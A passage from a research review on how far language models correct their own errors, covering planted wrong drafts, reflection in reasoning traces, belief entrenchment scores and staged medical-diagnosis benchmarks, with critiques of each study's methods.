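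Cheng and colleagues suspected that models follow reasoning they have rejected because they reuse parts of a draft without copying the whole. They measured this with the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four given numbers, using each once, to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, a wrong attempt might be 6 × 3 + 4 × 2, which makes 26. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation.

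In this example, changing one × to a + turns the wrong attempt into 6 × 3 + (4 + 2), which makes 24. Another right answer, 6 × 4 × (3 − 2), is four changes away. Cheng and colleagues found that the model's answers were closer to the wrong draft when it had seen the draft than when it answered from scratch. This remained true when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and when the researchers deleted a line that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas.

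Being close to a wrong answer is fine if the answer needs only a small repair, but accuracy also fell, which suggests that the models kept searching near the draft when the solution lay elsewhere. The branching-tree model described earlier has a similar problem when reflection rejects only the late steps of a solution and keeps the early ones.

As described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B also got worse over successive revisions, while a vote among its fresh attempts got better. Some of the drafts it revised were right, so the decline must include right answers it made wrong as well as any wrong ones it failed to fix. Cheng and colleagues picked this model because wrong drafts harmed it so badly, and they don't report the same decline in the models that were harmed less.

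### A flawed opening

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a "prefix dominance trap", in which a short, poor beginning makes it hard for a model to reach the right answer. The experiment used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Each model answered every AIME 2024 question 32 times. From each model, the researchers took ten wrong answers, all to different questions that the model sometimes got right, and kept only the first 15% of each answer. The model then continued each opening 16 times.

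When the models continued from openings taken from wrong answers, their accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when they started the same questions from scratch (19.88 points for the model with 14 billion parameters). Openings taken from right answers helped, but the same model still got about a quarter of its answers wrong with them.

These openings are as realistic as planted text can be, because the model wrote them itself. However, the researchers chose them by how the answer ended, so some may not contain an error. One of the paper's examples asks for a lower limit on the squared diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The opening sets up the right equations but states the goal as an upper limit. The model later corrects this and looks for the lower limit, but it makes a different mistake and gets 80 instead of 480. A poor opening may therefore do harm by starting the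 model on an awkward route, even if nothing in it is false. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers tested each model on only ten questions, with a different set for each model.

### The same error in the user's words and the model's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether it matters who appears to have made the mistake. In one condition, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer or wrong reasoning. In the other, the identical error appeared in the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui's measure compares the two:

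blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 65.2% of school mathematics problems when the error was the user's and 1.9% when the error was its own, which gives a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5% when they answered without a long reasoning trace. The table gives the models' average accuracy on each set of questions.

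| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own text | Own text, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics, with errors from real AI solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

For the last column, Tsui added only the word "Wait" after the error. This gave the models no information about where the error was or how to fix it, so they must already have been able to make many of these corrections.

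Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The clearest comparison uses a single model, Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. After an error in its own text, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without long reasoning and 89.4% of the time with it. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Most examples used to train ordinary chat models contain no words such as "wait" or "however", which often signal a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, half of the examples contain at least 30 such words in one collection and at least 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut Llama's blind spot by 76%.

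The two conditions also differ in where the model resumes. It begins a new reply after an error in the user's message, but after an error in its own text it may already have given an answer and can stop there, as in Tsui's 1 + 1 example. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this explanation from authorship. The distinction matters for self-critique loops because their critique step normally starts a new reply, often with the draft pasted into the prompt. The blind spot finding therefore applies better to errors within one continuous answer than to errors in a loop. Pasting the draft into the prompt doesn't solve the problem, however, since Cheng and colleagues presented their wrong drafts that way.

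### Recovery from altered steps

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had seven models write the first 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered one detail, for instance by changing a number or swapping multiplication for division. Each original model continued from the altered text as though it had written it, with no prompt to look for mistakes.

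| Model | School mathematics, from scratch | After the alteration | Competition mathematics, from scratch | After the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
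| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |

R1 recovered nearly every time on these two tests, but on a third, a set of school problems generated from templates, its score fell from 98.4% to 80.0%. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 points on school mathematics, much more than most of the models in Cheng's experiment lost when given a complete wrong draft. So the two papers differ more in emphasis than in data. Silver and colleagues wanted to know whether models without special training ever correct themselves unprompted, and found that the larger ones do so fairly often.

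One of their examples closely resembles the case of Maria's pens. The problem describes a building with 15 floors and 8 apartments per floor, three quarters of them occupied, but the altered text gave 6 apartments per floor. Llama 3.3 70B used the wrong figure and got 67.5 occupied apartments. It then wrote that half an apartment was impossible, went back to the question, found the 8 and finished correctly. The 2.5 boxes in Maria's case should have prompted the same check.

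In other cases, models corrected the error without mentioning it. In a problem about ice cream, the altered text gave 20 servings per carton instead of the 15 in the question, and Nemo 12B divided by 15. It may never have relied on the altered line, in which case it had no error to recover from.

### Why some models recover and others don't

These experiments used different models, questions and errors, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. Some explanations still fit better than others.

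The type of error probably matters a lot. Many of Silver's alterations contradict a number in the question, so rereading the question is enough to expose them. A wrong AIME solution from a strong model is a complete argument with a plausible flaw, and the question may not contradict any single line of it. Tsui's results are consistent with this. When errors were placed in the user's message, models recovered from 88% of those that GPT-4.1 had written into school problems, but only 62% of those from real AI solutions. The real solutions were to harder problems, though, which may explain some of the difference.

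The position of an error explains less of its effect than one might expect. Silver's alterations and the flawed openings both come near the start of an answer. Yet on competition mathematics, the alterations lowered R1's score by only 2 points, while the openings lowered the scores of models trained on R1's output by about 20. None of these experiments moved the same error from early to late in an answer, which would be the proper test of whether position matters.

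The length of the wrong text could explain some of that gap. Silver's openings were 100 tokens long, while 15% of a reasoning model's answer to an AIME question may well be over a thousand. But when Cheng and colleagues added a second wrong draft, it lowered the scores of all eight open models on general knowledge, whereas on competition mathematics it often made little difference and sometimes helped. If length were the main problem, the second draft should have lowered scores on both. On a multiple-choice question, two wrong drafts can easily pick the same option, and the model may then take their agreement as evidence that the option is correct. That seems a better explanation than length, although Cheng and colleagues didn't report how often the drafts agreed.

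Stronger models recover more, but larger models aren't always stronger. On AIME 2024, one wrong draft lowered Nemotron-7B's score by 14 points and that of GPT-OSS-20B, which is nearly three times as large, by 34. Training in long reasoning seems to matter more than size, as the two modes of Qwen3-32B suggest. It also helps models recover from errors that nobody planted. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of their failures on a mathematics test, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models, though the ordinary models did better on a logic test. Recovery isn't always visible in the written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often give the right final answer even when the planted error is still in their text.

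But every model in Cheng's experiment was a reasoning model, and so were the models that struggled with flawed openings. Training in long reasoning seems to help a great deal when the error is an altered number in an easy sum, but much less when it is plausible wrong reasoning on a question the model only sometimes gets right.

### How closely planted errors resemble a model's own

Silver and colleagues warn that their planted errors may be unusually easy to spot, because another model chose them and the tested model would often be unlikely to write them. They would have preferred to plant wrong continuations that the tested model was likely to produce, but the services they used didn't provide those probabilities. Text from another model can also make recovery harder. QwQ solved 66.4% of the school problems after an alteration to its own opening, but only 24.0% when Llama had written the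 opening as well. Silver and colleagues found that whether QwQ began its usual self-checking depended on the style of the preceding text.

Tsui made the most direct comparison by collecting errors that three small models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same errors were presented in a user's message, the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, far below the rates for planted errors. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, but even that is uncertain because they might have succeeded just as often on a fresh attempt without the error. Most of these models' natural errors seem to come from questions that are too hard for them, or from blind spots that remain regardless of who appears to have made the mistake. Tsui therefore describes the 64.5% as a property of the experiment, not an estimate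 of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

The wrong drafts in Cheng's experiment were natural errors, but they weren't always made by the model being tested. GPT-OSS-20B saw only other models' drafts, except when it revised its own answers over several rounds. Nemotron-32B was one of the three sources of drafts for every task, so some of the wrong drafts it saw were probably its own. Its score on AIME 2024 fell 16 points when it saw one wrong draft, close to the 20 points that models lost after their own flawed openings. A self-critique loop working on competition problems of moderate difficulty is more likely to lose about that much than the 34 points GPT-OSS-20B lost.

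## Studies of what models do in their written reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches an answer well before it stops writing. The rest of its reasoning is a self-critique loop within a single reply, where the first answer serves as the draft and stays in context as the model continues. Researchers can study these loops by collecting reasoning traces and marking where answers appear, without planting an error or adding a review prompt. This lets them study errors the model makes on its own, but causes are harder to establish than in an experiment.

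### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, from the fairly easy MATH500 to AIME. Each model wrote 3,427 traces. Another model listed every line that gave an answer, and Kang and colleagues called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

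A reviewer should leave a right answer alone, so this finding is less damning than it sounds. If 80% of first answers are right, a perfect reviewer will leave 80% of them unchanged. Counting reflections also gives extra weight to traces that repeat a right answer, since a trace that restates it six times adds six confirmations. The share of wrong first answers that stay wrong is more informative, and it can be estimated from the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report.

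| Model | First answers right | Final answers right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

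The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. Because reflection also made some right answers wrong, the true correction rates are at least this high. Even so, most wrong first answers seem to have stayed wrong.

Repair rates differed greatly between easy and hard problems, which the averages don't show. On the same net measure, DeepSeek-R1-0528 repaired about two thirds of its errors on MATH500 but only 4% on AIME 2024, as one would expect if some errors are harder to fix than others. Some of the MATH500 repairs may not be real. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the answers that the extracting model had picked out, and only about 5% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers on MATH500 were wrong, so a few extraction errors could account for many of the apparent corrections.

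Models also did more checking on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per trace on MATH500 and 3.7 times on the harder AIME 2025. Its checking still helped, though. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop its thinking at the first answer, the model wrote 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

None of this shows that the surviving errors were entrenched, because the model might also have got those questions wrong if it had started over. Kang and colleagues collected 32 traces for every AIME question, enough to check this, but the accuracies they report are averages over whole problem sets.

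### Why training on reflection still helps

Models trained on long, reflective traces do better, even though reflection seems to repair little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut successful traces after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth, then trained two small models on each version. They kept the total amount of text the same, so the versions with longer traces covered fewer problems. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six-answer traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one-answer traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3.

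Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with more reflection gives the model being trained several ways to solve the same problem. Training on examples of successful correction didn't help in the same way. They varied the share of traces in which a wrong answer became right from 0% to 100%, and the trained models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no trend. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for right answers, had a similar effect in two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points but the gain from reflection by at most 0.3. A model can therefore write longer traces and become more accurate without getting much better at reviewing its work.

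### Later studies of the same behaviour

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less correction in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. When the models checked their work after giving an answer, R1 corrected five answers, all by fixing the format, while QwQ corrected none and spoiled three. In one trace, R1 used a result about a different sudoku grid, wrote "Let's accept this for now" and later settled on a wrong answer, citing the time it had spent.

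The models were capable of correcting many of these errors. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the wrong answer, and prompted the model to work out why the attempt had failed and change its strategy. The model then answered 43 correctly. However, they used the prompt only on wrong answers, which a real user couldn't do, and they didn't compare it with a clean restart. They also found that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively.

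Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first full solution in a trace with the alternatives that the model wrote after it. They used Qwen3 models and others trained on R1's output, and concluded that the first solution is usually the best. In their main table, when the first solution was wrong, 92% to 99% of later ones were wrong too, depending on the model and the questions. The researchers also warn that later solutions spoil right answers in up to 21.2% of cases. But the table leaves out cases where both the first and later solutions were right, so that figure overstates how often right answers are spoiled.

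A bad later solution doesn't have to become the final answer. When Jiang and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's trace once its answer had settled, its accuracy on AIME 2025 barely changed, going from 61.1% to 61.3%. If later solutions had determined the final answer, stopping early would have raised accuracy by about four points, based on the figures in the main table. Kang's team, by contrast, lost 3.8 points on average by stopping the same model early, probably because their detector stopped at the first answer, whereas Jiang's method waited until the model gave consistent answers to several differently worded requests.

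Another of Jiang's experiments comes closer to showing entrenchment. The researchers inserted prompts at different points in Qwen3-8B's traces to tell it that it had made an error early on. While the model was still writing its first solution, it corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it did so only about 5% of the time. More often, it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic (64.2%) or left the error unchanged (31.1%). This resembles diagnostic momentum, in that an error becomes harder to remove as more text depends on it. Selection could explain some of the decline, since the model may have fixed the easier errors before the later prompts.

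Wolf and colleagues saw a small model often locate the first mistake in a chain when asked, so finding the error may not be the main obstacle. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rarely changed direction spontaneously, but that adding a cue to reconsider raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The cue corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. Together with the accuracies, those counts imply that it corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about the same share of the right ones. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. With the same rates, a model that started above 50% would have lost accuracy. On crosswords, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

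Models can also skip much of the checking without harm. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, stopped models from writing "wait" when the models had given the word a low probability. This made traces 8% to 19% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. Tsui, however, improved accuracy by adding "wait" immediately after a known error.

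### A wrong first step

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that comes before a model's first answer. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions and defined the first step as everything up to the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. They made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer was on average 40 percentage points less likely to be right.

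Liao and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recovering from early mistakes, but the gap they found could have other causes. Hard questions tend to produce both wrong early answers and wrong final ones. When they sorted the questions into three bands of difficulty, they still found gaps of 33 to 43 points, although difficulty also varies within a band. A first step can also lead to a wrong early answer because it is incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

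To test for a causal effect, Liao and colleagues took correct write-ups, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. A small model trained on R1's output got 28.5% right when given the altered write-ups as its first step, compared with 94.8% when given the unaltered ones. This shows that the first step affects the final answer. But the unaltered write-ups gave the model a correct solution, so the gap is much larger than the harm the altered ones would do compared with starting from scratch.

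Liao and colleagues tested models on 53 competition questions, with and without a wrong first step from the same small model. Seven of eight open models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the wrong step, a loss of between two and six answers. The largest, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected. The researchers had kept only first steps from which two smaller models failed to recover, which should make the harm look larger. These losses are the evidence for entrenchment here, and they are much smaller than the 40-point gap suggests.

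### A first guess that clashes with the reasoning

A model may also lean towards an answer before it writes anything. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this by making three reasoning models answer immediately, 64 times per question, and comparing those guesses with the answers the models reached by reasoning. On AIME 2024, the most common guess was right for one of the 30 questions with DeepSeek-R1 and for none with the other two models.

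Traces were 21% to 43% longer in the main results when the guess was further from the reasoned answer. In one example, R1 guessed that "strawberry" contains two r's. It then spelled out the word, correctly counted three and kept writing doubts about the result. A wrong first guess therefore lengthened the model's reasoning, whereas the medical students in Al Essa's experiment read faster after an early misleading detail.

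To show that the guesses caused the extra checking, Dang and colleagues trained a model on false statements about letter counts it had previously guessed well. Its traces were 455 tokens long and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 355 tokens and 89.5% for a version trained on false statements about other words. Training on true statements about counts it had guessed badly had the opposite effect. A false first guess therefore lowered accuracy somewhat, but the model usually still reasoned its way to the right answer.

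Dang and colleagues also removed the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. The model then wrote 31% to 53% less text after that answer. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on harder tasks, although the largest rise, on AIME 2025, came from only three of the 30 questions. The researchers think rereading the question returns the model to its original guess, because its attention to the question rose more than fourfold when it began to reflect. But removing the question would be a bad remedy in the example of Maria's pens, where the model could have found its mistake only by rereading the question.

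### The same kind of failure twice

Mathematics problems are easy to score because each has one right answer, but they leave out much of what people ask models to do. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models produce new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have an obvious wrong answer and one right answer that takes a little thought. The models either invented the questions or found suitable riddles that weren't already in the test. Three of the eight also judged the results. Each model was then told which of its questions had failed, wrote about what had gone wrong and tried again.

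The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Much of that increase could come simply from trying again, because the researchers kept every success and retried only the failures. If each retry also had a 23% chance of success, the total would reach about 41%. For questions the models invented, the same calculation gives 31%, but they reached 28%. For riddles they had found, it gives 49%, but they reached 60%. Reflection therefore seems to have helped when the models were choosing from existing material, but not when they had to write their own.

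When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce 74.7%, given how common each type of failure was. One model chose a riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoned that it wasn't part of the test, and chose it again on the second attempt.

They argue that reflection can entrench failures by rehearsing them, but each model may just have a persistent tendency to make certain mistakes, which would also appear on a clean restart. In their control retries, the model replaced the failed questions without writing itself any advice, and 88.8% of the failures were of the same type as before. With the three kinds of written reflection, the figure was about 84%.

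### Measuring whether a belief feeds itself

For many questions put to these systems, there is no answer key at all. He and colleagues designed the Martingale Score for such cases. Taking b as the belief at one point in the reasoning and Δb as the change that follows, they fit the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

across many questions. The score is the slope, β₁, which, as noted earlier, should be zero for a rational reasoner.

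Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and is waiting for a committee report that is equally likely to move her estimate to 90% or to 30%. The average of the two outcomes is still 60%, so her expected change is zero. If the average change is zero at every starting belief b, the covariance of b and the change Δb is also zero. The slope from regressing Δb on b is that covariance divided by the variance of b, so it is zero too.

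If three groups of forecasts start at 20%, 50% and 80% and move on average to 17%, 50% and 83%, the changes are −3, 0 and +3 points. The change rises by 6 points over a 60-point range of starting forecasts, so the slope is 0.1. He and colleagues found an average slope close to this for one kind of question. The slope applies to each step of the reasoning, so the effect could build up over a long trace.

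They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three system prompts and three kinds of question. The models forecast events, considered contentious opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contentious opinions. R1, the only model of the six trained for long reasoning, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others.

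All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief. This is a strange result for a measure of entrenchment, because that instruction should make a model more entrenched.

Another prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be cautious about reinforcing its beliefs. The average score was 0.072 with this prompt and 0.075 with no prompt, not a significant difference. On forecasts alone, the scores that He and colleagues report average about 0.018 with the prompt and 0.031 without it, so the warning may have helped a little. It made almost no difference on the other two kinds of question.

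### What else could produce a positive slope

A positive slope can also come from a model that starts out too cautious. In the report's first example of the score, where forecasts moved from 70% to 80% and from 30% to 20%, the slope is 0.5 regardless of how often the events occur. If the events first forecast at 70% do occur 70% of the time, the reasoning has made the model overconfident. If they occur 80% of the time, the reasoning has corrected a forecast that was too cautious. The argument for a zero slope depends on the starting beliefs being well calibrated, and a quick first impression may not be.

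Outcomes can help separate these cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In the group that started at 70%, moving to 80% improves the score from 0.17 to 0.16 if the true rate is 80%, but worsens it from 0.21 to 0.22 if the true rate is 70%. He and colleagues found that on forecasts, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, even after controlling for the model and the prompt. This suggests that timid starting beliefs are not the whole explanation. They found no such association for paper reviews. The contentious opinions had the highest average score, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

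The measure of belief is a more serious problem. The probabilities came from a judge, usually GPT-4o, that read the reasoning and gave a rating after each step, rather than from the model itself. The slope therefore partly describes how the judge responds to an argument. The judge also received all the steps at once, even though it was told to base each rating only on the steps so far.

A judge influenced by how a trace ends could create a positive slope even when the reasoning is balanced. Suppose every trace starts at 50% and is equally likely to end at 80% or 20%. The judge might rate the start as 55% when the trace ends at 80%, and as 45% when it ends at 20%. The rated starting belief would then predict the direction of every change, but only because the judge had seen the ending. Random rating errors have the opposite effect, since a start rated too high by chance will tend to be followed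 by a fall. The bias could therefore go either way, and nobody has measured its size.

He and colleagues checked that other judges agreed with GPT-4o. Its judgments had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people. But the people did the same task as GPT-4o, so their agreement doesn't rule out the problem. A better test would show the judge one step at a time, or stop the model at each step and ask for its own probability.

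### Reasoning that the trace leaves out

The trace may also be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Dang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity while it processes the question is highly correlated with the guess it would give if forced to answer at once. On one set of letter-counting questions, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess without any written reasoning was right 55.8% of the time. The experiments with planted errors also showed that models can reach the right final answer while an error is still in their text.

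When a model repeats £15 six times, it might be because its first answer is still in the text, or because it was already likely to answer £15 before it wrote anything. The written reasoning could look identical in both cases. One test is to delete the first answer and let the model continue. The model should then be able to reach £18 if the first answer was responsible, but will probably return to £15 if it was already likely to give that answer.

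## Tests of models that diagnose patients in stages

In studies of diagnosis, researchers split a patient's case into pieces, such as the symptoms, the examination and the laboratory results, and show a model one piece at a time. The model can name a diagnosis early and change it later. The researchers can then compare its last diagnosis with the one it gives when it sees the whole case before answering. This comparison helps show whether the model repeats its first answer because that answer is already in front of it, which a reasoning trace can't show.

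These tests differ from tests of intrinsic self-correction because the model receives new information at each stage. A model that changes its diagnosis after seeing a blood test hasn't shown that it can find errors by rereading its own work.

### First and last answers to the same case

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, turned 1,035 cases from five sets of medical questions into a staged test called MINT and gave it to 11 models. In one arrangement, the model saw the question and the answer options first. It was told to wait until it had enough information before answering, and it could revise its answer at any later stage. In the other, the model saw the same pieces of evidence in the same order, but the question came at the end. The second arrangement is much like a clean restart, since the model has all the evidence and no earlier answer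 in view.

Many models answered before they had all the information about the patient. Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, although that figure seems to describe GPT-5-mini rather than all 11 models. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average and GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7. Med42-70B, a model with extra medical training, answered 99.9% of the questions before seeing any information about the patient.

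The table shows results for the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last two columns give the correction and corruption rates between the first answer and the last, calculated from the published changes. Four models are missing because they never answered more than a tenth of the cases.

| Model | First answer right | Last answer right | Right when the question came last | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
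|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 85% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 58.8% | 58.9% | 22% | 8% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 56% | 11% |
| Med42-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% | 32% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 26% | 62% |

GPT-5-mini corrected most of the errors it made by answering too soon, and it finished almost exactly as accurate as when it had no earlier answer in view. An early error remained in the final answer in only 3.5% of cases, and the model would probably have got some of those wrong anyway.

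Med42-70B, by contrast, kept an early error to the end in about 27% of cases, but its total error rate was only 21% when the question came last. So in at least 6% of cases, it ended with an early error that it would have avoided if the question had come last. This is entrenchment as defined here, unless seeing the answer options early did separate harm. The same calculation gives at least 4% for Med42-8B.

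The paper's headline result is that models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones. This ratio varies widely. On one set of skin cases, it was 0.18 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that mostly made its answers worse, and 38.8 for Med42-8B. A high ratio can also reflect poor initial answers, because a model that guesses before it has any information about the patient has many errors to correct.

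### When the model must ask for the evidence

MINT gives models the evidence without their having to request it. Real doctors have to decide which tests to order, and models did much worse when they had to do the same. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, covering the first visit, the first week on the ward and the plan for long-term treatment. In each round, models had to request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis.

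In 630 pairings of a model with a case, the model gave a diagnosis in both the first and last rounds. Of the 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right at the end. Of the 307 that were right at first, 151 (49.2%) were still right at the end. Braitsch and colleagues call this pronounced anchoring and write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but by their own figures the rate was only about 1.3 times as high.

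The scoring also makes anchoring look worse than it was. A broad diagnosis could earn full marks in the first round, but by the third the answer had to include details such as the genetic subtype and risk category. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia in the third. The scoring still counted 26 of the 29 that had started right as having deteriorated, because they left out part of the classification. A model that updates its diagnosis but omits a detail isn't anchored in the usual sense. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6% over the rounds.

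Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, whereas Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are tiny, but they make it doubtful that all language models are prone to anchoring. The experiment also didn't test models that saw the complete file without first committing to a diagnosis, so it can't separate the effect of entrenchment from the difficulty of the cases.

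It does clearly show that models obtained less of the available information in the third round, 26% compared with about 57% in each of the first two, as the average number of requests fell to 1.8. They therefore missed many results that could have changed or refined a diagnosis, much as the misled participants in the Swiss trial failed to ask about the pain. Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69).

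The written reasoning gave little sign of this. For 17 models with full reasoning traces, 91% of traces passed a threshold for good clinical reasoning, and Braitsch and colleagues marked errors such as anchoring or premature closure in only 8.8%. A model can reason sensibly from the results it has even when it lacks the most important one.

### Answering too soon

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that could not revise a submitted diagnosis. They broke 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and gave models ten possible diagnoses. After each observation, the model could wait or submit a diagnosis, and submitting ended the case. Three AI models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence singled out one diagnosis, and the study counted any earlier submission as premature.

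Qwen3-8B submitted a diagnosis too early in 99.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 24.6%. Longer reasoning made this much worse, with all seven models tested submitting too early in at least 94% of cases when it was switched on. Qwen3.8-27B's rate rose from 36.6% to 94.1%, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. This is surprising because long reasoning helped models recover in the experiments with planted errors. Perhaps it helps a model find a mistake when it has all the facts, but also helps it build a convincing case from too few.

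Feng and colleagues then replaced each premature submission with a decision to wait until the marked point. In cases that had originally ended too early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The models could often reach the right diagnosis once they had the evidence. Like oracle stopping, though, this intervention uses information a real user wouldn't have. Models can also wait too long: Claude Opus 4.8 submitted too early in only 11.3% of cases, but it never gave an answer in 59.8%.

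The experiment also varied the order of the findings, which would make no difference to a perfect Bayesian. Rearranging the early observations changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the outcomes. But when a model had waited for sufficient evidence in both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities. The order seems to have affected when models committed to a diagnosis more than the probabilities they gave at that point. This is evidence against strong anchoring, at least in the cases where the model waited for sufficient evidence in both orders.

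Misleading findings had more lasting effects. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a strong or weak version of a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points compared with the weak one, and the additional belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after all the original evidence had arrived. Norman's objection to the student experiment applies here too, since the model cannot detect that a finding was inserted to mislead it. The objection is weaker where the finding arrived after the evidence had already singled out the right diagnosis. Models still shifted towards the wrong diagnosis in those cases.

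Some kinds of evidence seem to prompt an early answer. In MINT, Fang and colleagues varied when laboratory results appeared in ten-turn cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately in 75.0% of cases when the results came at the second turn, and in 13.9% when they came at the fifth. The percentages correspond to only about 36 cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

### A different meaning of premature closure

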